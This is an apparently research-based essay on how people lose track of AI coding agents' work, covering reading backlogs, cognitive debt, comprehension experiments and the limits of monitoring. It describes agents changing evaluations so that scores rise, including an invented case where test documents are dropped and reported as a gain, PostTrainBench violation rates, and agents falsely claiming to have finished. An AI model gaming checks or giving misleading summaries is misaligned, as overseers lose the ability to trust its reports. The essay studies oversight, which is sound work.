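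The loss may be partly luck. A difference of 14 documents in 700 is about one standard error, assuming the two scores are independent. The new model might also do better on the long documents, and it would match the old one overall if it got 164 of the 300 right, or about 55%. The researcher can't yet say that the new model is worse, but she has no evidence of any improvement, and the summary had led her to think there was a large one.

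At level 1, she needed to notice that the evening's score came from 1,000 documents and the morning's from 700. Both counts were in the logs, but the percentages didn't show them. At level 2, she needed to understand that the two percentages were not comparable. At level 3, she needed to foresee how the mistake would affect the rest of the project. Any model that scores between 71% and 80% on the shorter test looks better than the old one, although the old one would beat it on the same documents. If the agents keep comparing new models with the old 71%, they could accept a series of harmful changes and record each as progress.

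Tests suggest that it is not rare for agents to change an evaluation. Du and colleagues labelled every experiment that five agent programs submitted on PostTrainBench, and changes to the evaluation were the most frequent rule violation. Violations of any kind appeared in 32.9% of the experiments submitted through Codex and 8.2% of those submitted through Claude Code, with both running the same language model, Kimi K3. The benchmark rewards high scores, so agents in an ordinary project may break such rules less often. But a person reading the summary would have the same difficulty whether an agent had changed the test to raise its score or to save memory.

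### How long it takes to catch up

Suppose the researcher decides to read everything before she trusts the 78%. If she needs 3 minutes for each commit and 2 minutes for each run, the night's work takes her

64 × 3 + 40 × 2 = 192 + 80 = 272 minutes,

or a little over four and a half hours. The agents have produced about 18 minutes of reading for every hour they worked.

The times per item are assumptions, and 3 minutes is probably too short for a commit that changes how training works. The sum also leaves out time for checking how commits interact. Two changes that are harmless on their own can do damage together, and 64 commits make 2,016 pairs. She could save time by reading one diff between the evening's code and the morning's, since later commits will have replaced some of the earlier changes. That would show her what the code does now, but it would not explain the 40 scores, because most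 of those runs used versions in between.

More generally, if agents make *c* commits and *r* runs a day, they create *R* = 3*c* + 2*r* minutes of reading. If the researcher can spend only *T* minutes a day on it, and *R* is greater than *T*, her backlog grows by *R* − *T* minutes a day. If every night is like the one in the example and she has four hours a day for reading, she falls behind by 32 minutes a day. After twenty working days she has more than ten hours of unread work, and much of it describes code that no longer exists. If the agents work around the clock at the same rate, *R* rises to about 435 minutes, which is nearly all of an eight-hour day.

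Adding agents raises *R* but doesn't change *T*. A researcher who wants to keep up has to slow the agents down, find a faster way to understand each change, or leave some changes unread. Most people will leave some unread, which is often sensible. In the example, the researcher might have read the commits that touched the evaluation in ten minutes, and she would have found the missing documents. But she would have had to decide to start with those commits, and the summary reported a gain of 7 points without indicating that the evaluation had changed.

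In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August, the agents that Anthropic employees directed interactively worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what the company can get from its agents, and they describe employees building tools to see what the agents are doing. An hour of agent time is not necessarily an hour of useful work, so the ratio doesn't show how much of the output was worth reading.

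The total number of agents is also large. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a set of figures about its own operations. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. This is Anthropic's own count, and it doesn't show how many agents each researcher was responsible for, which would matter more for situation awareness.

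A figure from Anthropic's filing for its planned sale of shares better reflects the load on one person. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports from the filing that the company's engineers each contributed, on average, more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions in September. These figures are also self-reported, and more code doesn't always mean more to understand, since some of it may be routine. But if an engineer's daily code took ten minutes to read in 2024, 45 times as much would take seven and a half hours at the same speed.

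## Why directing an agent teaches less about the code than writing it

Even a researcher who reads everything her agents write will probably understand it less well than code she wrote herself. To write an evaluation script, she has to decide which documents to count and how to compute the score, then run the script and work out why it fails the first time. Each step tests her understanding of the script and corrects her mistakes. To review an agent's script, she only has to judge whether it looks right, which she can do without forming a definite idea of how it works.

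Endsley and Kiris drew a similar contrast between active and passive processing to explain why people lost track of an automated navigation task. The contrast is easier to test with code, because an experimenter can ask people about a program they wrote and one that a language model wrote for them. Several groups did this in 2026. Their participants, mostly students with some professional developers, worked on small programs rather than on experiments that an agent was running.

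### Programming as building a theory

Long before coding agents, Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that the main product of programming is the programmers' knowledge of how the program solves its problem, which goes beyond what the program contains. The code and documentation are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. A person who has a theory can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

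A programmer who has the theory of a program can say what real-world activity each part deals with and why that part is written as it is. When someone wants the program to do something new, she can see how the request resembles what the program already does, and so where the change belongs. In the overnight project, a researcher who wrote the data filter knows that it keeps the evaluation texts out of training. Someone who has only read the filter may see a rule that discards certain documents, and would have no reason to object if an agent loosened it.

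Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a particular computer. One team had written a good compiler, and a second team wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second team had the annotated code, extensive design notes, and the first team's advice. Even so, in several important cases it proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's simple structure. The patches were unnecessary because the compiler already had suitable features, which the documentation described at length. The first team spotted these problems at once and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first team's help. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made it ineffective.

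His other example is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for several years, starting when it was still being designed. They relied on what they already knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any further documentation that would help them. The programmers who ran particular installations had documentation and full guidance, but they regularly ran into problems that the first group could easily solve.

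These are anecdotes, from Naur's own experience or from people who told him about theirs, so we can't use them to separate the effect of writing a program from the effect of spending years with it. Active work on someone else's program may eventually teach as much. Naur also claimed that nobody could write the theory down completely, even in principle, because it depends on seeing similarities that no rule captures, as when people recognise a face. Even if he was wrong about that, people who build a program usually know things about it that they haven't written down, and a researcher taking over a program that an agent built may have no such person to ask.

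Naur called a program dead once the team that had its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs and produces useful results. People notice only when they want a change and nobody can respond intelligently. A new team can revive the program by rebuilding its theory. *Programming as Theory Building* (2016), a blog post with the same title as Naur's essay, suggests that his account of how programmers modify programs applies directly to most research software. When agents write the code, part of a research project can be dead in this sense even if the researcher never leaves, because the project can fill with code whose theory no person ever had.

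### Cognitive debt in a team

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a team of students building a software product quickly for an entrepreneurship course. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places, and the team had stalled. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, no one could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system should work together.

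Storey calls this loss of understanding across a whole team "cognitive debt". In *Cognitive Tours*, Storey (2026) defines it as a state in which no one on the team can confidently explain how the system works or predict the impact of a change. This is close to lacking the upper two levels of Endsley's situation awareness. Storey distinguishes cognitive debt from technical debt, which consists of shortcuts in the code that make it hard to change, and from intent debt, which is the lack of any record of what the system is for and what constraints it must respect. A team can have tidy code that passes every test and still have a great deal of cognitive debt.

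Writing even messy code takes effort that leaves the programmer with at least a partial mental model of it. A programmer who accepts generated code may not build one, and over months the gaps add up across the team. Storey accepts that programmers have always used code they did not fully understand, but the gap can now grow faster and be harder to notice.

One warning sign of cognitive debt is that someone makes a change expecting one result and gets another. This sign is less useful in research, where people run experiments because they can't predict the result, and a surprise may be a discovery. More useful signs in research are that people become reluctant to touch a part of the code, or that they lose track of who understands what and ask their own AI systems instead of each other.

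The stalled team is a single case, and Storey did not compare it with a team that had written its code by hand, which might also have stalled. Some practitioners think the debt can be worth taking on. They argue that people can reconstruct what they need to know when they need it, and that managers have always had to trust work they didn't understand in detail. A manager, though, can usually ask the colleague who did the work. A researcher can ask the agent, but its account may be wrong, and she may not know enough to tell.

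### Finding planted errors

Whether the debt is worth taking on depends partly on its size. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured it in individuals. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers who could program in Java. Each participant wrote one short program alone, made another by chatting with a language model, and only read a description of what a third should do. One of the programs, for example, turned percentages into grades. The two programs that each participant produced had to pass a set of tests.

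The participants did not know that they would later have to find errors in code. The experimenter planted four errors in each of the two programs that a participant had produced, and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. A planted error might add one to a number or reverse a condition. The participants then searched for the errors by reading the code.

| | Self-written | Made with the chat model | Unseen |
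|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Time per error found | 32.5 seconds | 41.6 seconds | 87.2 seconds |
| Correct lines wrongly marked as errors | 3 of 127 marks | 4 of 116 marks | 17 of 134 marks |
| Found errors that participants said they remembered | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

The times come from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and tasks. The plain averages are longer (37.1, 60.4 and 108.5 seconds) but in the same order. One sentence in the paper reverses the comparison between self-written and unseen code, although the table of results is clear. The difference between unseen code and code made with the chat model is large and well supported, but the difference between self-written code and code made with the chat model is less certain. The best estimate is that people found errors 22% faster in their own code than in code made with the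 chat model, but the data fit anything from 1% to 38%.

Participants also worked faster with the chat model, taking 14 minutes 31 seconds on average to produce a program, compared with 24 minutes 41 seconds without it. They then spent 30 seconds longer searching the chat model's program for errors than searching their own. At that rate, a person would have to search the same program about twenty times to lose the ten minutes saved. This supports the view that cognitive debt can be worth taking on, at least for small programs. But the calculation leaves out the errors that participants never found, which were 20% of those in the chat model's code and 11.5% of those in their own. In research, a missed error can do much more harm than the loss of a few minutes because other people may build on the wrong result.

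The participants did not use the time they saved to do more checking. Oertel and colleagues reviewed the screen recordings and saw no obvious difference in how people verified the two programs. Ten participants said they checked the generated code only superficially. One stopped when the tests passed and called the rest "a problem for my future self".

Much of the advantage of self-written code came from memory. If the percentages in the table apply to all the errors found, participants remembered the original code for about 74 of the 124 errors they found in their own programs, and for about 38 of the 112 they found in the chat model's. They worked out the rest, about 50 in their own code and 74 in the chat model's. Remembering the exact text is less important for a researcher with a version history, because a diff would have shown every planted error at once, but a diff doesn't explain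 the reason for the original line. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that their test may partly measure recall, though people who rated their understanding higher also found errors faster.

How people used the chat model also seemed to matter. Participants were slower to find errors if more of their final program came straight from the model or if they had copied more of the task description into their prompts, and slowest if they did both. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and careless people may be both more likely to copy and worse at finding errors. But the result fits the idea that people learn by putting a problem into their own words.

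### Students who could not recognise their own code

People who use a chat model still have to copy the code into their program and make it fit. A coding agent does this for them. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a small website for a game like noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. About half had an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write most of the code themselves. Both systems used GPT-4.1.

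The students had up to 50 minutes and did not know a test would follow. They then answered twelve questions about their own code without being able to look back at the files, although some questions included a short piece of the code.

| Question | Agent | Restricted chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
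| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

Students could get half of the questions about two equivalent pieces of code right by guessing, so the agent users could barely recognise their own code. This loss is minor in itself, since they could have opened the file. The 23-point gap on questions about the code's purpose matters more, because it remained when the code was on the screen, which makes it a failure of comprehension, level 2 of situation awareness.

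The groups did equally well on the questions about changes, which are the closest to level 3. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that the agent users understood how the website behaved without understanding the code. If the second explanation is right, a person can predict some effects of a change without knowing much about the program. A language model wrote the questions to fit each student's code, so one group's questions might have been harder, but the researchers checked samples from both groups and found no important differences.

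In a later task, the students had 20 minutes to add features to their websites, such as a reset button and a new way to win, and everyone now had the restricted chatbot. The former agent users scored slightly higher, though they should have done worse if only understanding mattered. Adjusted for background knowledge, their lead was about 4 points out of 100, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 points worse to 24 points better. The experiment therefore can't show which group was better at extending its code.

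Balepur and colleagues explain this result as two effects that cancel out. The agent users started with more accurate websites, which were easier to extend, but understood them less. On a scale from 0 to 1, the analysis divides the overall difference as follows:

0.177 (better starting code) − 0.204 (poorer understanding) + 0.065 (everything else) = 0.038.

Among students whose first websites were equally accurate, the order reversed, and agent users would have scored about 14 points lower than chatbot users. This comparison is uncertain because chatbot users whose websites were as good as the agent's had probably done unusually well, and a quiz on background knowledge can't fully adjust for that. The experimenters also didn't determine how well each student understood their code, so something else, such as motivation, could explain both good understanding and good extensions.

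The explanation is still plausible. If a researcher only wants to build on an agent's code, the code may be good enough to make up for her poor understanding of it. But when she suspects that the code is wrong, she has to rely on her own understanding. The students added features to websites that mostly worked, and did not have to find out why a website had gone wrong.

The agent users who reviewed each changed file separately scored 78% on the questions, and those who accepted changes by sending the next prompt scored 62%. There were only seven students in the first group and six in the second, and the careful reviewers also knew more to begin with. Even they scored below the chatbot group's average. Careful review may help, but these students learned less from it than the chatbot group did from writing code.

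Oertel and colleagues summarise related experiments with mixed results. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, and those with AI assistance scored lower on a quiz afterwards, especially if they had delegated the coding. Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied 15 people working on an existing codebase. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, improved their performance but not their understanding of the codebase, although people who frequently verified the AI's work tended to understand more. Alakmeh and colleagues studied 21 people and found no major difference in understanding with and without AI. A loss of understanding therefore seems common but not inevitable, and probably depends on how much of the thinking a person hands over.

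### Checking the result instead of the code

People who use an agent may also look at the code less often. In *The Vibe Paradox*, Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) recorded 11 students, each in two 20-minute sessions. In one session, GitHub Copilot Chat suggested changes for the student to apply. In the other, an agent in the code editor Cursor made the changes itself. Each student used one system on their own project and the other on an unfamiliar program.

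With the chat system, students read the code after 62% of their prompts on the unfamiliar program and 73% on their own program. With the agent, they read it after only 34% and 29%. They looked at the running app more often with the agent, after 83% of their prompts, compared with 47% with the chat system. Students using the agent most often went straight from a prompt to the app, without reading the code or the agent's description of what it had done. In almost half of their prompts to the chat system, students asked how the code worked or asked for code and where to put it, but they did so in only 6% of their prompts to the agent.

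A researcher who checks an agent's work by reading the table of scores is like a developer who checks a website by using it. This is often sensible for a website, because the user will see most of what matters. But a score of 78% looks the same whether the evaluation is sound or, as in the invented example, an agent has removed 300 of the test documents.

Schutz and colleagues also measured the students' brain activity with electrodes on the scalp (EEG). They estimated mental load from the ratio of slow "theta" waves at the front of the head to faster "alpha" waves further back. On the students' own projects, this ratio was typically about 2.6 times its resting level with the agent and 2.0 times with the chat system. It was lower on the unfamiliar program, but still higher with the agent than with the chat system. Another signal, which the researchers took as a measure of how strongly people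 are drawn towards what they are doing, stayed close to neutral with the agent. They concluded that people lose interest in work they delegate and do not save any mental effort.

This experiment is far too weak to support that conclusion. The EEG data for students using the agent on their own projects come from three people. Different students used the agent and the chat system on the same kind of project, so the differences may reflect the people rather than the systems. Schutz and colleagues did not test these differences statistically, and their 7,924 two-second recordings don't make up for having so few people. The students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment said the agent took little mental effort, which is evidence against that conclusion.

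The finding about where students looked is better supported, because the researchers compared each student's behavior on both systems and found a large, statistically significant difference. But the two systems also had different editors and usually different language models. Students read less code when they used an agent, but it is only an inference that they understood less, because the researchers did not measure how well anyone understood the code.

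### How well people judge their own understanding

A researcher who knew exactly how well she understood the code could decide when to read more of it. The experiments suggest that people can judge this to some extent. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who agreed more strongly that they understood their code scored higher on questions about it, and their ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in scores. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, each extra point on a five-point rating was associated with 20% less time per error.

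Of the 33 participants whose ratings Oertel and colleagues analysed, 27 rated their understanding of the program they had made with the chat model at 4 or 5 out of 5, although participants on average missed a fifth of the errors in such programs. Of the 33, eighteen gave the same rating to the program they had written themselves, twelve rated their own higher, and three rated it lower. After the search for errors, every participant agreed that they generally understand generated code less well than their own. People may know this in general and still not apply it to a particular program.

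Storey is more pessimistic, citing research by Shaw and Nave (2026) in which people who adopted an AI system's answers with minimal scrutiny became more confident even when the AI was wrong. Storey thinks this helps explain why teams notice cognitive debt so late. The two views can be reconciled if ratings distinguish fairly well between people who understand more and people who understand less, but are too high overall. A low rating would then be a useful warning, but a high one would not justify skipping a check.

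The ratings also concern code that people had just produced. A researcher who comes back in the morning may judge correctly how well she understands yesterday's code but not know how much of it has changed since.

### From small programs to a research project

The programs in these experiments were tiny compared with a research codebase. Each task in Oertel and colleagues' experiment required a single function. The main file of the websites averaged about 125 lines for agent users and 83 for chatbot users. Some of Oertel and colleagues' participants saw little difference in understanding for such small programs but expected the difference to grow with program size. It probably would, because a person can reread a short function in a minute but can't reread a whole project whenever they need to. But nobody understands every part of a large system, even one written entirely by people, so any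 advantage from writing code applies only to the parts a person wrote themselves.

The comparison between self-written code and the chat model's code probably understates the problem when an agent works overnight. People who use a chat model see each piece of code as it arrives, try it and often have to fix it. A researcher who writes directions in the evening and finds the code in the morning is more like the participants who read a description and then worked on code they hadn't seen. Those participants missed a third of the errors and took more than twice as long on each error they found. The researcher may already know most of the project, which should help, but she hasn't seen the new commits.

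The effect of stronger AI systems is less clear. Oertel and colleagues used a fairly small model on their own computer and switched off its step-by-step reasoning, while Balepur and colleagues used a model from April 2025. Researchers could use much stronger models by late 2026. In trials before the experiment, the smaller model failed the grade task on all ten first attempts when it had only the task description, so participants had to work on its code and probably learned from doing so. Five thought that mistakes they had made while programming later helped them find the planted errors. If an agent gets everything right the first time, its user loses this chance to learn. Oertel and colleagues suggest that a better model might instead write code that is easier to understand because it is closer to what programmers expect.

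Most of the participants were students, and an experienced researcher should understand more of what she reads. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students with more background knowledge understood their code better, even when an agent had written it. But with the agent, their websites were no more accurate than the beginners', so an observer could not tell from a good result whether the student understood the code.

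These experiments also tested people soon after the work, and none tested them again later. A researcher may need to take over the code months later, when she would have forgotten much of it even if she had written it herself. Having written it might help less by then, or she might still remember the reasons behind the code after forgetting the details.

Finally, the participants in the two main experiments did not know that anyone would test their understanding, so they had little reason to build it. Oertel and colleagues cite three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, with 172 people each, in which relying on an external aid improved people's performance on a task but worsened their scores on a surprise memory test. The memory loss almost disappeared when people had to use the aid but knew about the test in advance. Those tasks did not involve code, but the result suggests that people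 can delegate work and still learn from it if they expect to need the knowledge. A researcher who expects to take over from an agent could study its changes with that in mind.

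## Watching agents while they work

A researcher could try to keep up by watching the agents work instead of reconstructing their work the next morning. Most coding agents display their messages, commands and edits as they go, so she could notice a bad change and stop the agent before it builds on that change. But people are poor at watching machines that rarely go wrong, and much of what she would see is the agent's own description of its work. The evidence comes from laboratory tasks and from software developers, few of whom were doing machine-learning research.

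### Attention, trust and surprise

Vigilance is the ability to keep looking out for something that seldom happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial in equal steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. New text keeps appearing in an agent's log, but the event that matters may be just as rare. In the invented night of 64 commits, one commit made the scores misleading, and its message accurately described it as a way to save memory. To be sure of catching it, the researcher would have had to read the other 63 just as carefully.

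People also check a machine less once they trust it, and may check it less than they should, which psychologists call complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that it occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not cure it. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and two colleagues, people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They missed far more of the system's failures if it had been steadily reliable than if its reliability kept changing, but they did well when watching the system was their only task. A researcher who plans her next experiment while an agent works is dividing her attention in the same way, and having that time free is a large part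 of the reason to use an agent.

Checking an agent's work less often is sometimes sensible. Suppose a ten-minute check would always find a serious mistake, the agent makes one in 2% of its tasks, and each missed mistake wastes five hours of the researcher's time. If she skips the check, she loses an average of 0.02 × 300 = 6 minutes per task, which is less than the check takes. If a missed mistake would waste a 40-hour week, she would lose an average of 0.02 × 2,400 = 48 minutes by skipping the check, so she should check. But she can only estimate the 2% from mistakes she has found. If she checks less often, she will find fewer, and the agent will seem more reliable even if it hasn't changed.

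An alert and sceptical supervisor can still miss something she did not think to look for. In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied pilots of highly automated airliners and described "automation surprises", in which the aircraft did something the crew did not expect or failed to do something they expected. The automation was usually working as designed. For example, it might have changed modes by itself while the displays did little to draw attention to the change. Crews often found out from the way the aircraft moved.

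A researcher who worries that training will become unstable may follow the training curve closely and never open the evaluation script. Pilots can at least study a fixed list of autopilot modes, but an agent can write a new script for each problem, so no one can list in advance every way it might respond to a memory error.

### Reading the agent's own account

A researcher who checks on an agent mostly reads the agent's own descriptions of its work, followed by a summary at the end. If the agent has misunderstood something, the summary will probably contain the same misunderstanding. A pilot monitoring an autopilot has more independent feedback, because the altimeter measures the aircraft's height whether or not the autopilot is working properly.

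A summary can also mislead without containing anything false. The agents in the invented example, which skipped 300 long test documents to save memory, might have reported the night's work like this:

| Line in the summary | Why it is accurate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy is now 78%, up from 71% | Both scores are in the results table | The scores come from 700 and 1,000 documents |
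| Fixed a memory error in the evaluation | The error no longer occurs | The fix removed the hardest documents |
| Completed 40 runs | All 40 produced a score | Most of them used different versions of the code |
| All automated tests pass | They do | No test checks how many documents the evaluation uses |

A useful summary has to leave out most of a night's work, but the agent decides what to leave out. The agent treated its handling of the missing documents as a repair, so it has no particular reason to list it as a change to the evaluation.

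Some agent reports are wrong. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 41% said they often saw an agent claim to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken, and 39% said they often got output that looked plausible but was incorrect. The developers were answering from memory, so the survey shows that the problem is familiar but not what share of reports are false. Measuring that would require comparing a sample of reports with the logs and the code.

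An agent's explanation of its reasons can be wrong too. One developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) estimated that this happened about 10% of the time, and said the agent sounded so confident that you couldn't tell when it was wrong. Another developer skimmed the agent's reasons alongside its changes and was satisfied if the two matched. That check would expose an agent that says one thing and does another, but it would miss the mistake in the invented example, where the change matched the stated reason.

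### What developers do while an agent runs

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, most of them very experienced programmers. Twelve worked at the same company as the researchers, Microsoft. The developers described four forms of oversight:

- **A priori control:** setting limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task.
- **Co-planning:** working out a plan with the agent and dividing the task into small parts.
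- **Real-time monitoring:** watching the agent and intervening while it works.
- **Post hoc review:** checking and correcting the result.

The developers rarely monitored agents in real time. Most never looked for the agent's reasoning, and some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Intervening could be frustrating. One developer found that giving an agent the right information did not get it back on track, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

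Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers could manage without watching the agents because they delegated small tasks, which the agents finished quickly. If so, it may not be safe to leave an agent unwatched when it works all night. The interviews also predate the agents of late 2026, which can work alone for much longer.

Most of the checking therefore happened afterwards, and developers took shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the changes for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent when they knew little about the subject. One developer, who hadn't known the programming language Go a month earlier, had released a feature written in it after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another insisted on understanding every line of code,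 because colleagues would make decisions that depended on it.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since no one can inspect everything an agent does. In an experiment, though, passing tests only help if they cover the evaluation as well as the program.

Park and colleagues, who watched developers work with their usual agents, divide supervision into seven stages:

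| Stage | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal and limits, often with the agent's help |
| Monitor | Reads the agent's messages, commands and edits as they appear |
| Wait | Leaves the agent alone and does something else |
| Review | Inspects and tests the finished work |
| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct |
| Manual fix | Makes the correction by hand |
| Update assets | Puts lessons into files that guide the agent next time |

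One developer alternated between reading the agent's output and doing something else, and stopped the agent if anything looked badly wrong on returning. The developer was sampling the agent's work more than watching it. This can work well if problems stay visible until the next check, but a commit that removed test documents an hour earlier may already have scrolled off the screen.

Park and colleagues also studied Reddit discussions, first marking 1,114 relevant passages in 30 threads. Of these, 366 were about reviewing and only 73 were about monitoring. The counts are consistent with the interviews, but they don't measure how developers spend their time, because people may have more to say about reviewing.

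Some of the Reddit developers tried to keep understanding the agents' work. One read the code and talked with the model while it was working, to stay engaged. Another occasionally rewrote a risky piece of code without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head". Others put their effort into detailed plans so that they could leave agents alone, in one case for days. Some said planning had taught them how the finished system should work. But even a good plan records only what a researcher asked for, and she also needs to know where the agent departed from it.

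Park and colleagues described the seven stages but did not test whether some ways of supervising work better than others. They also showed participants Sheridan's stages of supervision before asking them to draw their own, which may have influenced the drawings.

Developers reported more monitoring in Wu and colleagues' survey, run in August and September 2026, than in the interviews. In the survey, 57% said they watched an agent's output and intervened when needed. But the survey differed from the interviews in its participants, agents and wording, and someone who glances at the screen every ten minutes could agree with that statement. Developers most often intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% gave a risky or destructive command as a reason.

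Many developers would rather have the agent stop and ask than watch for the right moment to step in. A check-in is a planned point where an agent pauses for a person to inspect or approve its work. In the survey, 65% wanted one before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted one when their instructions were ambiguous. Whether a check-in would have caught the missing documents depends on what counts as critical. A research team might require one before changes to its main dataset but forget the script that computes the score.

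People may not look closely when an agent asks for approval. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action, such as running a destructive command or reading sensitive files, without close review. The figure was 61% among careful code reviewers and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70% against 43%). Heavy users may be more likely both to hear of such problems and to approve actions without close review, but the difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. A record of approvals is therefore poor evidence that someone knew what the agent was doing, although not every such approval is a mistake, since it is reasonable to approve a familiar, harmless command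 without much thought.

Developers also seem to decide how much autonomy to give an agent largely by personal habit. Differences between people accounted for 28% of the variation in the autonomy they gave, while differences between kinds of work, such as testing and security, accounted for only 2%. Developers who gave agents more autonomy did not use more safeguards to make up for it.

Supervising agents is tiring even when they save work overall. Of the developers, 83% said agents reduced their workload, but 58% found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did, so the rest may have few records to check if they miss something. Developers who found it harder to monitor agents while doing other tasks were also somewhat more likely to say that they approved code they didn't fully understand. The correlation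 is weak (0.24, where 1 is perfect), but it is consistent with the idea that complacency comes from divided attention.

These results are all self-reported by volunteers. The researchers kept 203 of 583 responses and discarded the rest, mostly because people had answered too quickly to be credible, so the 203 may still include some careless answers.

### Ten developers on an unfamiliar project

Screen recordings measure how long people watch an agent more reliably than surveys do. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) recorded the screens of ten experienced developers as they added features to a web application for golf tournaments. The application had about 67,000 lines of code, and none of the developers had seen it before. They had up to two and a quarter hours to work through six tasks with GitHub Copilot, and 136 automated tests measured how far they got. (This is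 not the 15-person study by Qiao and colleagues that Oertel and colleagues cite.)

The developers also explained what they had done and how their solution worked. Three language models graded the explanations, taking into account the code each developer had submitted, and the researchers refined the grading rules until the models mostly agreed. The understanding score ran from 0 to 14 and covered only the first two tasks, because not everyone reached the later ones.

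Working code and understanding usually went together, but not always. One developer's code passed 112 tests, but the developer scored 0 for understanding and explained, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." Another developer's code passed only 31 tests, but that developer scored 10. Anyone judging by the tests alone would have thought the first developer was much better prepared to take over the project.

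In this small group of ten developers, time spent watching the agent work was linked much more closely to understanding than to progress. The five with the higher understanding scores watched for about 27% of their time, compared with 11% for the other five. One person in the higher group watched for almost 40% of the session, but the gap would still be about 13 percentage points without that person. Developers who passed more tests watched only slightly more than those who passed fewer, and nearly all of that difference came from the same person.

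Watching might help people understand, since they see each change in order and with its purpose. Or people who already understand may find watching more worthwhile. The recordings don't establish which explanation is right, and they show only which window was active, not whether anyone was paying attention. The gap in understanding was also modest without the developer who scored 0. The other four in the lower group averaged 8.5 points, compared with 10.8 for the four who did well on both measures.

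The pattern was different for reading code. The four developers who did well on both measures spent 1.5% of their time on it, while the four who did worse on both spent 7.7%, although one person accounted for most of that. The developers who did well spent more time than the others trying out the application, and tested it themselves from the command line. But people can learn more about a website by using it than about research code by running an evaluation script, so reading code may matter more in research.

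Developers with lower understanding asked the agent to check its own work more often, in 22% of their prompts compared with 15% for the others. The developer who scored 0 asked for a check in almost 30% of prompts. The groups that asked most often also spent the least time running tests themselves. Qiao and colleagues observed these patterns in ten people and did not test them statistically. But a developer could easily mistake the agent's reassuring answer for having checked the work themselves.

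### How many agents one person can follow

Watching takes time, so a researcher can follow only so many agents. Engineers who study teams of robots call the largest number one person can effectively control the fan-out. The usual formula depends on the neglect time *NT*, which is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and the interaction time *IT*, which is how long a person needs to put it right:

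fan-out = *NT*/*IT* + 1.

Suppose each agent can work alone for 30 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of the researcher's time. While one agent works, she can attend to 30/5 = 6 others, so she can run seven in total.

This assumes that she turns to each agent the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added two kinds of waiting. An agent may wait in a queue while she deals with another one (*WTQ*), or it may wait because she has not noticed that it needs her (*WTSA*, where SA stands for situation awareness). The formula becomes

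fan-out = *NT*/(*IT* + *WTQ* + *WTSA*) + 1.

If each agent waits 5 minutes in the queue and another 5 minutes before she notices it, the result is 30/(5 + 5 + 5) + 1 = 3 agents instead of 7. Interaction time also includes the time she needs to remember what an agent was doing, which Cummings and Mitchell call cognitive reorientation. If that adds 5 minutes, her interaction time is 10 minutes and the result falls to 30/(10 + 5 + 5) + 1 = 2.5.

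Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits with 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated drones in two half-hour sessions. The drones flew and navigated by themselves, but the operator had to revise their plans when something unexpected happened. Three people used each of the four versions of the software. In the most automated version, the drones armed and fired their weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

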